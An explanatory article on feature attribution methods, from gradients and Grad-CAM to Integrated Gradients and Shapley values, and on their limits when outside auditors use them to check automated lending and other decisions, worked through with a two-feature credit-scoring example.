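# Feature attribution methods and their use in independent oversight of AI systems

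## What a feature attribution is and what an auditor asks of it

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a model's output in terms of its inputs. Each input, such as the income on a loan application, a pixel in an X-ray or a word in a sentence, is called a feature. An attribution method gives every feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to a prediction, and software usually displays these numbers as a bar chart or, for images, a heat map. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, appeared in 2016 and 2017. SHAP is based on a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

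Engineers use attributions to debug their own models. Oversight becomes relevant when companies also give attributions to outsiders. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg observed in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that lenders, employers and benefit offices increasingly have to explain automated decisions. The person who receives the explanation may have no reason to trust the company that produced it.

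A model is usually written as a function *f* that takes a list of features *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) and returns one number *f*(*x*), such as a credit score. An attribution method is a function φ(*f*, *x*, *x*′) that takes the model, the input and often a baseline *x*′ (a reference input for comparison) and returns *d* numbers, one per feature. Many methods also satisfy completeness, meaning that the *d* numbers add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). *Feature Attribution from First Principles* counts any mapping from an input and a model to *d* numbers as an attribution method, a definition that includes useless methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no method is free of assumptions and that a score has meaning only relative to the choices behind it.

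### Four questions behind one chart

Take a lender whose model uses two features, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. It counts income only up to 50 and subtracts twice the debt:

*f*(income, debt) = min(income, 50) − 2 × debt

The lender approves scores of 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 8 scores 50 − 16 = 34, so the lender refuses her. How much did her income contribute?

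The question could mean how the score reacts to a small change in an input. Another thousand pounds of income would not change her score, because she is already above the cap, but another thousand of debt would lower it by 2 points. Gradient methods compute this sensitivity.

Someone else may want to know why she scored lower than a reference case, such as a typical approved applicant with an income of 45, debts of 2 and a score of 41. Her score is 7 points lower because her higher income adds 5 points and her higher debt subtracts 12. Baseline methods such as Integrated Gradients divide this kind of difference among the features. In the words of *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), they "accumulate sensitivity from a baseline to the input".

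Perturbation methods measure the effect of removing a feature. A model that expects an income figure cannot run without one, so the method has to substitute another value, which could also be a real applicant's income. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that such substitutes are ambiguous. A debt of zero, for example, may mean that the information is missing or that the applicant owes nothing. Suppose the method substitutes the averages over all applicants, an income of 30 and debts of 5. With the average income in place of her own, the applicant would score 14, so her income contributed +20. With the average debt in place of her own, she would score 40, so her debt contributed −6. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, removes one feature at a time and records the change in the score.

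| What the number measures | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per extra £1,000 | 0 | −2 |
| Share of the difference from a typical approved applicant | +5 | −12 |
| Effect of replacing the feature with the average applicant's value | +20 | −6 |

All three rows are correct. In one, income is irrelevant, and in another it outweighs debt by more than three to one. A bar chart titled "contribution to the decision" could show any of them.

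The two lower rows differ here only because they use different reference values, since this model is a sum of one part for income and one for debt. When features interact, the two methods can give different results even with the same reference values. Sarpong and Commey use the model *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because setting either one to zero reduces the output to 0, so its attributions add up to 2 rather than 1. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the features 0 and 1, although the model and the prediction are unchanged.

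Shapley methods such as SHAP are partly baseline methods and partly removal methods. They remove each feature repeatedly, with different combinations of the other features present, and average the effects. These averages add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) credits Covert, Lundberg and Lee with showing in 2021 that many attribution methods are removal-based explanations that differ in how they remove features and how they summarise the result.

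None of these methods shows what causes the real-world outcome, which is what many readers of the chart want to know. Suppose the applicant pays off 3 of her 8 in debts by borrowing from a relative, and the lender's form does not record the new loan. Her score rises to 40 and the lender approves her, but she owes as much as before and is probably no more likely to repay. An auditor who edits the debt field and reruns the model changes only the form and learns nothing about the applicant's finances.

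Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analyse the problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). They put feature attribution on the lowest rung because it involves no intervention on the process that generated the data. That seems too strict for methods that rerun the model on altered inputs, and their own table of examples lists altered prompts under intervention. But these methods intervene only on the model, so drawing conclusions about repayment and default requires a separate causal account of borrowers. Sarpong and Commey remark that researchers who publish attributions rarely state such an account.

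### Local scores, global scores and other kinds of explanation

The numbers in the table are local attributions because they concern one applicant. A global attribution summarises many predictions, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's local scores. Joshi and colleagues warn against drawing global conclusions from local attributions without averaging them in this way over a stated population. For example, if income gets a score of zero for an applicant who earns 60, that is no evidence about applicants who earn 30.

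Some global measures also assess how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, rather than how much it affects the output. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature among all the applicants and measures how much the model's errors grow. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of importance, and the difference matters to an auditor. If a lender's model penalises certain postcodes for no good reason, shuffling the postcodes will change many scores but may hardly affect accuracy, so postcode gets a low permutation importance despite the penalty.

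A counterfactual explanation, unlike an attribution, is an altered input, usually the nearest one that would have changed the decision. For the refused applicant it is "debts of 5 instead of 8", which brings the score to exactly 40. An attribution of −12 or −6 for debt does not contain that information. An attribution of +20 for income also does not mean that a pay rise would help her, since with an income of 70 she would still score 34. Counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would output if a given feature were changed, has to be computed separately.

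Attributions also differ from models that are readable by design. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) distinguishes models simple enough for people to reason about directly from post-hoc methods, which build an explanation for a complex model after training. The two-feature score above is simple in this sense, so anyone with the formula can work out every answer in the table. Attribution methods are for models that have no such formula, or whose owners will not disclose it.

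### The people involved and what they can see

The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. In lending, these might be a software company and a bank, or two departments of the same bank. Either the developer or the deployer can be the audited party. The software company is a system vendor if it sells the scoring system together with explanations of that system's decisions. A tool vendor sells software for explaining or testing other people's models, often including disparity metrics, which compare outcomes or errors between groups. The external auditor examines the system and is neither the audited party nor under its direction. A regulator sets or enforces the rules, and may audit directly or rely on an auditor's report. In lending, the affected person is the applicant, who usually sees one decision and perhaps one sentence of explanation.

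The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input) and the gradients, and it allows an auditor to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and can include output probabilities or some of the activations. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and internal test results.

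Perturbation methods only require running the model, whereas gradient methods require access to its weights (*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, 2023). A black-box auditor can therefore compute occlusion scores or a sampled form of SHAP, but not Integrated Gradients. Even white-box access typically excludes the training data (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024), so an auditor with every weight of the lender's model might still have to ask the lender who the "average applicant" is. How much access an audit should include is disputed.

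### Three uses for an attribution

An auditor may want an attribution to find a suspicious dependence, to check a reason the lender gave an applicant, or to confirm that a dependence is absent.

Finding a dependence requires the least accuracy from the attribution method, because the auditor can check the result directly. Suppose the lender's model also takes the applicant's postcode, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and the method gives postcode a large score. The auditor can then submit two applications that differ only in postcode. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls two such inputs a responsive pair if the model gives them different decisions, and a single responsive pair proves that the decision depends on postcode. The attribution only told the auditor where to look, so if it was wrong, the auditor has lost some time.

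Checking a reason is harder, and the difficulty depends on whether the auditor can choose the inputs. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts. An auditor who can query the model lowers the debt from 8 to 5, sees the decision change, and has good reason to accept the lender's explanation. An auditor who cannot choose the inputs is in a much worse position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this case, in which an auditor or a group of users can only pool decisions and explanations for people drawn from the ordinary population. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the person. Testing the rule requires several other people in the same region. With many features, the regions are often so small that nobody else falls in them, and the explanations could be made up without anyone being able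 to tell. Their proof does not cover Shapley-based explanations, which do not specify a region, though that hardly makes them easier to check. Auditors also cannot count on affected people to notice a bad explanation. Galinkin cites user studies in which people trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, even a wrong one.

Confirming that a model does not use a feature is the hardest of the three, because it is a claim about every input. One example can establish a dependence, but no number of examples without one can rule it out. Suppose the lender's model also subtracts 10 points from applicants in certain postcodes who have no debts. An applicant there with an income of 45 and a clean record scores 35 and is refused, but would score 45 and get the loan if she lived elsewhere. The original applicant owes 8, so every row of the table correctly shows a contribution of zero for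 postcode. A global average would barely reveal the penalty either. If one applicant in 200 meets both conditions, replacing the penalised postcodes with unpenalised ones raises the average score by only 0.05 points.

A score of zero also does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Many methods guarantee that a feature the model ignores scores zero, but the converse can fail. In the top row of the table, income scores zero although the model uses it. Even if an auditor established that postcode plays no part, other features could still carry the same information about ethnicity. If ethnicity is not an input to the model, the attribution contains no score for it.

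Direct testing has the same asymmetry, but the number of queries it needs can be calculated. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who draws random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature under examination. A pair is responsive if the model's output differs between the two inputs. If a fraction ε of all pairs is responsive, the auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs to find one with probability 1 − δ. For a 95% chance, that is about 300 pairs if one in a hundred is responsive and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. A finite number of queries does not guarantee finding dependences rarer than the chosen ε. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves normally under test, and Casper and colleagues caution that developers who know about a black-box test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

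Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the features, Yadav and colleagues prove that one counterfactual explanation is enough. The difference between the applicant and her nearest counterfactual is proportional to the weights, so if postcode does not differ between the two, its weight is zero and it plays no part in any decision. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the outcome, the number of queries grows in the worst case with the size of the tree. Both results require the auditor to know the class of model in advance and the audited party to answer truthfully.

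## Gradients as a measure of sensitivity

The top row of the lender's table, 0 for income and −2 for debt, is a gradient. To find one without calculus, raise a single input by a tiny amount, leave the others alone, rerun the model and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. Raising the applicant's debts from 8 to 8.01 lowers her score by 0.02, and −0.02 ÷ 0.01 = −2. As the step shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative of the score with respect to debt. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, one per feature:

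φᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient depends on the applicant. For someone who earns 40, below the cap of 50, the income entry is 1 instead of 0. The gradient also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debts in pounds rather than thousands of pounds, the debt entry would be −0.002. Ranking inputs by gradient therefore makes sense when they share one scale, as the pixels of a photograph do, but not when one is income in thousands of pounds and another is age in years.

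### One backward pass

Rerunning the model once per feature is slow for images, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. For neural networks, backpropagation, the procedure developers also use for training, gives the derivative for every input in one backward pass. A network is a long chain of simple steps, each with a known derivative, and by the chain rule of calculus the derivatives along a chain multiply. Software first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then calculates how strongly the score reacts to each value in the last layer, uses those results for the layer before, and continues until it reaches the inputs.

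The lender's model is small enough to do by hand. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a ReLU, the lender's formula becomes:

*f* = 50 − ReLU(50 − income) − 2 × debt

The score falls by 1 for each unit that the ReLU outputs, so the backward pass starts with −1. At an income of 60, the ReLU receives −10 and is off, so its derivative is 0 and the gradient for income is −1 × 0 × −1 = 0. At an income of 40, the ReLU receives 10 and is on, so its derivative is 1 and the gradient for income is −1 × 1 × −1 = 1. Debt bypasses the ReLU, and the gradient for debt is −2 in both cases.

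In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to measure how sensitive an image classifier was to each pixel. They had trained the classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among its red, green and blue values, then displayed the results as an image called a saliency map.

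"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (Simonyan et al., 2013) tested whether the pixels with the largest derivatives lie on the object, as expected, in a competition for locating objects in photographs. The method took the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the background's from the lowest 30%, and a standard segmentation algorithm used these colours to outline the object. The error rate was 46.4%. The winning system, which was trained on marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%, but Simonyan et al.'s own entry from the previous year was also trained on marked positions and had 50.0%. Gradients therefore contain information about where the object is. The result is weaker evidence that they explain the classification, because a classifier that recognised ships by the surrounding sea would do badly in such a competition even if its saliency maps were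 accurate.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches saliency maps in this form and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". This description fails when a model depends on a feature but no longer responds to small changes in it.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of this problem, which researchers call saturation. Their function is *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), which rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2. Because *x* is the only input, it must account for the whole increase, yet the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0.

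The zero gradient is correct for small changes, since moving *x* from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. It is not evidence that the model ignores *x* or that the output would have been the same at *x* = 0, and it doesn't show how far the flat stretch extends.

In an audit, this can hide the worst cases. Suppose the lender deducted one point for each point on a neighbourhood risk index, up to a maximum of 10. An applicant with an index of 5 would lose 5 points, and the gradient would be −1. An applicant with an index of 30 would lose the full 10 points, but the gradient would be 0. The method would therefore give the index a score of zero for the applicants with the largest penalty.

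Removing features one at a time does not fully solve the problem either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output because the other keeps the sum at 1. The output changes only when both are removed. Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this saturation by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

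Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers dimmed images towards black and recorded the class score from Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the score had already levelled off at a fifth of full intensity. The scores before the final step, which squeezes them into probabilities, levelled off too, so that step alone does not explain the saturation. The researchers hypothesized that gradients flatten only after the network has learned a feature well. If so, a plain gradient is most likely to miss the features that a model has learned best.

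### Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues found in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that multiplying each derivative by the input's value made saliency maps much clearer. The product *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ estimates how much the output would drop if the input were zero, assuming the slope stays constant. For the refused applicant, debt gets 8 × −2 = −16, which is exactly right because the model is linear in debt. Income gets 60 × 0 = 0, even though her score would fall by 50 if she had no income. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) confirms that the product is also 0 in the saturation example.

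Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the attribution measures as well as the resulting image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates this with two investments whose final value is 1.05 × *x*₁ + 10 × *x*₂. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first accounts for most of the final value. The input's units cancel in the product, so products are easier to compare across features than gradients.

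A drawback of gradient times input is that any feature with the value 0 scores 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball. They add that some of the sharpness in these maps may come from the photograph rather than the model. Likewise, if a lender codes women as 0 and men as 1, sex scores 0 for every woman, however much the model penalises women.

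Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If one input contributed 3 and another 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. In symbols, input *i* receives

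*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ / *z*ⱼ) *r*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from *i* to unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the total that unit *j* received, including its constant term. The common ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid division by almost zero.

LRP with the ε-rule does not solve saturation in a network of ReLUs, although Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the attempts to do so by measuring a feature's overall contribution instead of its local slope. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in such a network the rule gives the same numbers as gradient times input, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves this by a different route. The rule in effect replaces the slope of each unit with the ratio of its output to its input, and for a ReLU both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The slope and the ratio differ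 for smoother units such as sigmoids, but in the paper's experiments the ε-rule produced no meaningful attributions for these units, because the ratio can become enormous when the input is near zero. The equivalence does not cover the other LRP rules.

Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that gradients can miss a pattern the network uses. They trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, using negative examples that contained only one of them. In the sequence they display, gradient times input missed GATA altogether. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They chose the example, but the network could not have done the task without using both patterns.

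LRP is still in use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error and checks the resulting maps against gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. The perturbation method is the most independent of these checks because it uses no gradients.

### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps look speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. To investigate, Smilkov and colleagues altered an image so slightly that people could not see the difference and the classification stayed correct. The derivatives for a single pixel nevertheless swung sharply. They conjectured that much of the speckle is meaningless local variation of this kind, and proposed averaging it away:

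φ(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + noise)

Here ∇*f* is the gradient and each of the *n* terms uses fresh random noise. They recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The researchers compared maps for 200 randomly chosen images and judged the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare with and that the speckle might be a faithful description of the network.

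Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of a blurred model, whose output is the average over those copies. For the applicant who earns 60, noise with a standard deviation of 10 puts about 16% of the copies below the cap, so income scores 0.16. With a standard deviation of 5, it scores 0.02. The lender's actual model has a sensitivity of 0 at that point, so an auditor cannot interpret either score without knowing the noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also finds that some copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and add noise of their own, as applicants with negative debts would in the lender's case.

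### Guided backpropagation

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that reduce noise by adding noise, such as SmoothGrad, from methods that alter backpropagation, such as guided backpropagation. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to get clear pictures of the patterns that activate units in a network's higher layers, where an earlier technique had produced nothing recognisable. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU if it was on during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive, which removes the influence of anything that lowers the score. The resulting pictures are sharper, but the researchers say that the method does not compute a true gradient.

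The saturation example shows the consequences, because two different ReLU networks can compute min(*x*, 1). One computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) and the other computes *x* − ReLU(*x* − 1), which are equal for every *x*. In both, the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it. The first network has no other path from *x* to the output, so *x* scores 0 everywhere. The second also has a direct path, so *x* scores 1 everywhere. The true gradient in both networks is 1 when *x* is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1.

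Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for any given input should also receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They criticize layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for failing this requirement, which true gradients meet, but the objection cannot apply where LRP reduces to gradient times input. An auditor using a method that fails the requirement could get different attributions for two lenders whose models always agree on an applicant.

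### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports another defect of guided backpropagation, which gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph of both animals. An older method, CAM, separated the classes but worked only on networks with a particular final structure. Adapting a standard network to that structure required retraining and raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

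Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer the patterns may be parts of objects. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of these maps and averages it over each map, which gives one weight per map. It then adds the maps together according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

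αₖ = average over all cells of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

where *y* is the class score and *A*ₖ is the *k*-th feature map. Suppose that for "cat" a map of pointed ears has a weight of 2 and a map of snouts has a weight of −1. A cell where the ear map reads 3 and the snout map 0 gets 6. A cell where the ear map reads 0 and the snout map 4 gets −4, which becomes 0, so the evidence against "cat" disappears from the picture.

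When Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the object-location test with the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM's first guess was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for Simonyan's gradient maps and 57.2% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better, with an error rate of 45.1% against Grad-CAM's 46.4%. Grad-CAM locates objects better than plain gradients but shows less detail. Its heat map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16-by-16 block of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Galinkin repeats a related criticism from medical imaging, that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted region what the model used within it.

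Researchers have since adapted the method to newer networks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions a version for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It also mentions randomisation tests in which attractive saliency maps did not reflect what a network had learned.

### What gradient methods require

A gradient exists only where the output changes smoothly with the input. ReLUs have a kink at zero, but *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that such points are too rare to matter in practice. A decision tree's output, however, changes only in jumps. If a tree refuses everyone with debts above 7, its output jumps at 7 but is the same at 7.5 and 8. Its gradient is zero for every feature and every applicant, except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. The same is true of a sum of many trees. Features such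 as postcode cause a similar problem even in a neural network, because a postcode cannot change by a small amount.

Backpropagation also needs the model's weights, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. If the interface returns a numerical score, an auditor can still approximate the gradient by changing each feature slightly. For a lender's model with 30 numerical features, this takes 31 queries, one for the original input and one for each changed feature. The auditor can also use this method to check a gradient the lender supplied. If the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", a small change will nearly always leave the answer the same.

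Galinkin classes SmoothGrad as usable only on differentiable models, but also cites a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that its results agree on average with those of a variant of LIME that needs only the model's outputs for noisy inputs. An auditor with enough queries can therefore estimate a smoothed gradient without access to the model's internals. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM cannot be estimated this way because they use the network's internal values. LRP generally cannot either, but in a ReLU network an auditor can estimate the scores from LRP's ε-rule by multiplying each estimated derivative by the input's value.

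### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers apply the 2013 formula to something new. *STAR* (2026) examines a robot controller that turns camera images into movements. The controller outputs a list of numbers rather than one class score, so the researchers hold the direction of the chosen action fixed and differentiate a single number that measures support for it. They then calculate how much of the gradient falls on the object the robot is meant to handle. Before their modification, the gradient was often weak on the object, or spread over the robot and the background. The modification could strengthen the gradient on the object without visibly shifting the network's attention weights, which people often read as showing what a model is using.

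*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* differentiates with respect to the training data. It takes a score for the influence of one training image on one test prediction and computes how sensitive that score is to each pixel of the training image. The resulting map could help trace a bad prediction to a detail in the training set. An auditor would need the training images as well as the model's weights.

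*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) changes the model rather than the gradient formula. Developers train the network on inputs altered to mislead it (adversarial training) and smooth its feature maps, so that similar images with the same prediction get similar saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed in 2017 that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner. Developers can retrain a model in these ways, but an auditor of a finished system cannot, because retraining produces a different model. If an audited party presents stable maps from a retrained network, the auditor needs to confirm that the same network makes the decisions.

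## Baselines and integrated gradients

Gradient times input gave the refused applicant's debt an attribution of −16. This is her score minus the score she would have with no debts, so the method compares her with a debt-free applicant although its formula contains no baseline. Attributions that add up always involve such a comparison. A model that returns 5 for everybody uses no features, so every attribution should be 0, and the total is 0 rather than 5. Attributions therefore cannot always add up to the output itself, but they can add up to the difference between two outputs, because the constant cancels. This is why completeness refers to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs at the input *x* and the baseline *x*′.

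Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the model's output. An applicant with no income and no debts scores 0. Relative to that baseline, the refused applicant's 34 points split into +50 for income and −16 for debt. But few people want to know how she compares with someone who has no income.

### Integrated Gradients step by step

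Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages each feature's gradient along it:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient, and the term in front of it is the distance the feature travels. Software approximates the integral in four steps:

1. Divide the line into *m* equal steps.
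2. Compute the gradient at the end of each step.
3. Average the *m* gradients for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the feature's distance.

The baseline here is the average applicant, who has an income of 30, debts of 5 and a score of 20. Along the path from the baseline to the refused applicant, income rises from 30 to 60. The score's gradient with respect to income is 1 until income reaches the cap of 50, two-thirds of the way along, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore ⅔, which multiplied by the distance of 30 gives income an attribution of +20. Debts rise from 5 to 8 with a constant gradient of −2, so their attribution is −6. The two attributions sum to 14, the difference between the refused applicant's score of 34 and the baseline score of 20.

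With too few steps, the software misjudges where the gradient changes:

| Steps | Income | Debt | Total (exact value 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 5 | 18 | −6 | 12 |
| 20 | 19.5 | −6 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | −6 | 13.8 |

A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so it does nothing to fix the saturation problem. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the total with the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and to add steps if the two don't roughly match. An auditor who knows the baseline can make the same check with two queries. The check would catch a careless calculation, but it would miss false attributions that add up to the correct total, such as +7 for income and +7 for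 debt, which also add up to 14.

Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes continuously. A decision tree's gradients are zero, so a feature such as debt scores 0 even when the decision changes along the line from the baseline to the input. The scores then don't add up to the change in output, which violates completeness.

Integrated Gradients has exposed defects in neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. The cause was a design flaw that kept the network from combining atom and bond features properly. They also found that the name "Charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. In both cases, the attributions suggested a defect that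 the developers could check for by other means.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would show whether a poor result came from a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model or unnatural test inputs. So they argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, such as completeness.

Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score. If the model does not use a feature, that feature must score zero. The name is confusing because the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity in the everyday sense, fails the first part. For *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) at *x* = 2, the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline of 0 to the input. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second,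 so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives *x* an attribution of 1, which is the whole increase in the output.

With a baseline of 1.5, the gradient is 0 all along the line, so the attribution is 0. This doesn't violate sensitivity, because the output is 1 at both ends, but it means that a badly chosen baseline can bring back the saturation problem. The lender in the earlier example deducts a point for each point on a neighbourhood risk index, up to 10. With a baseline of 0, an applicant with an index of 30 gets an attribution of −10 for the index. If the average index is 12 and the lender uses it as the baseline, her attribution is 0.

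Linearity concerns models that are sums of other models. If a bank adds two credit scores together, each feature's attribution for the combined score must be the sum of its attributions for the two. In a narrower sense, linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. This follows from the broader sense and the rule about unused features. The lender's model is min(income, 50) plus −2 × debt, so debt gets −6 relative to the average applicant regardless of anyone's income.

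Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only true gradients. At *x* = 2 with a baseline of 0, *x* gets an attribution of 1 in both ReLU versions of min(*x*, 1), which guided backpropagation treated differently.

### Whether the axioms single out the straight line

A straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input, and other routes can give different attributions that are also complete. In the earlier example, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (1, 1), the straight line from (0, 0) gives each feature ½. Each feature's gradient is the other feature's value, so a route that raises *x*₁ first and *x*₂ second gives (0, 1), because *x*₂ is still 0 while *x*₁ moves.

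Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with two claims. The first is that only methods that add up gradients along a route satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule about unused features. The second is that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry. A symmetry-preserving method gives two features equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

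Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where larger demands never reduce the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to neural networks, so routes that double back also satisfy the axioms. For *x*₁ × *x*₂, suppose a route goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It gives *x*₁ a score of −1 and *x*₂ a score of +2. The total is correct, but *x*₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

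Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature score below zero if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the rule that unused features score zero are exactly the averages over routes on which no feature reverses direction. That still leaves many methods, including the Shapley value, which averages over all the routes that move one feature at a time. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to *x*₁ because it is the smaller value all along the route, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems subjective.

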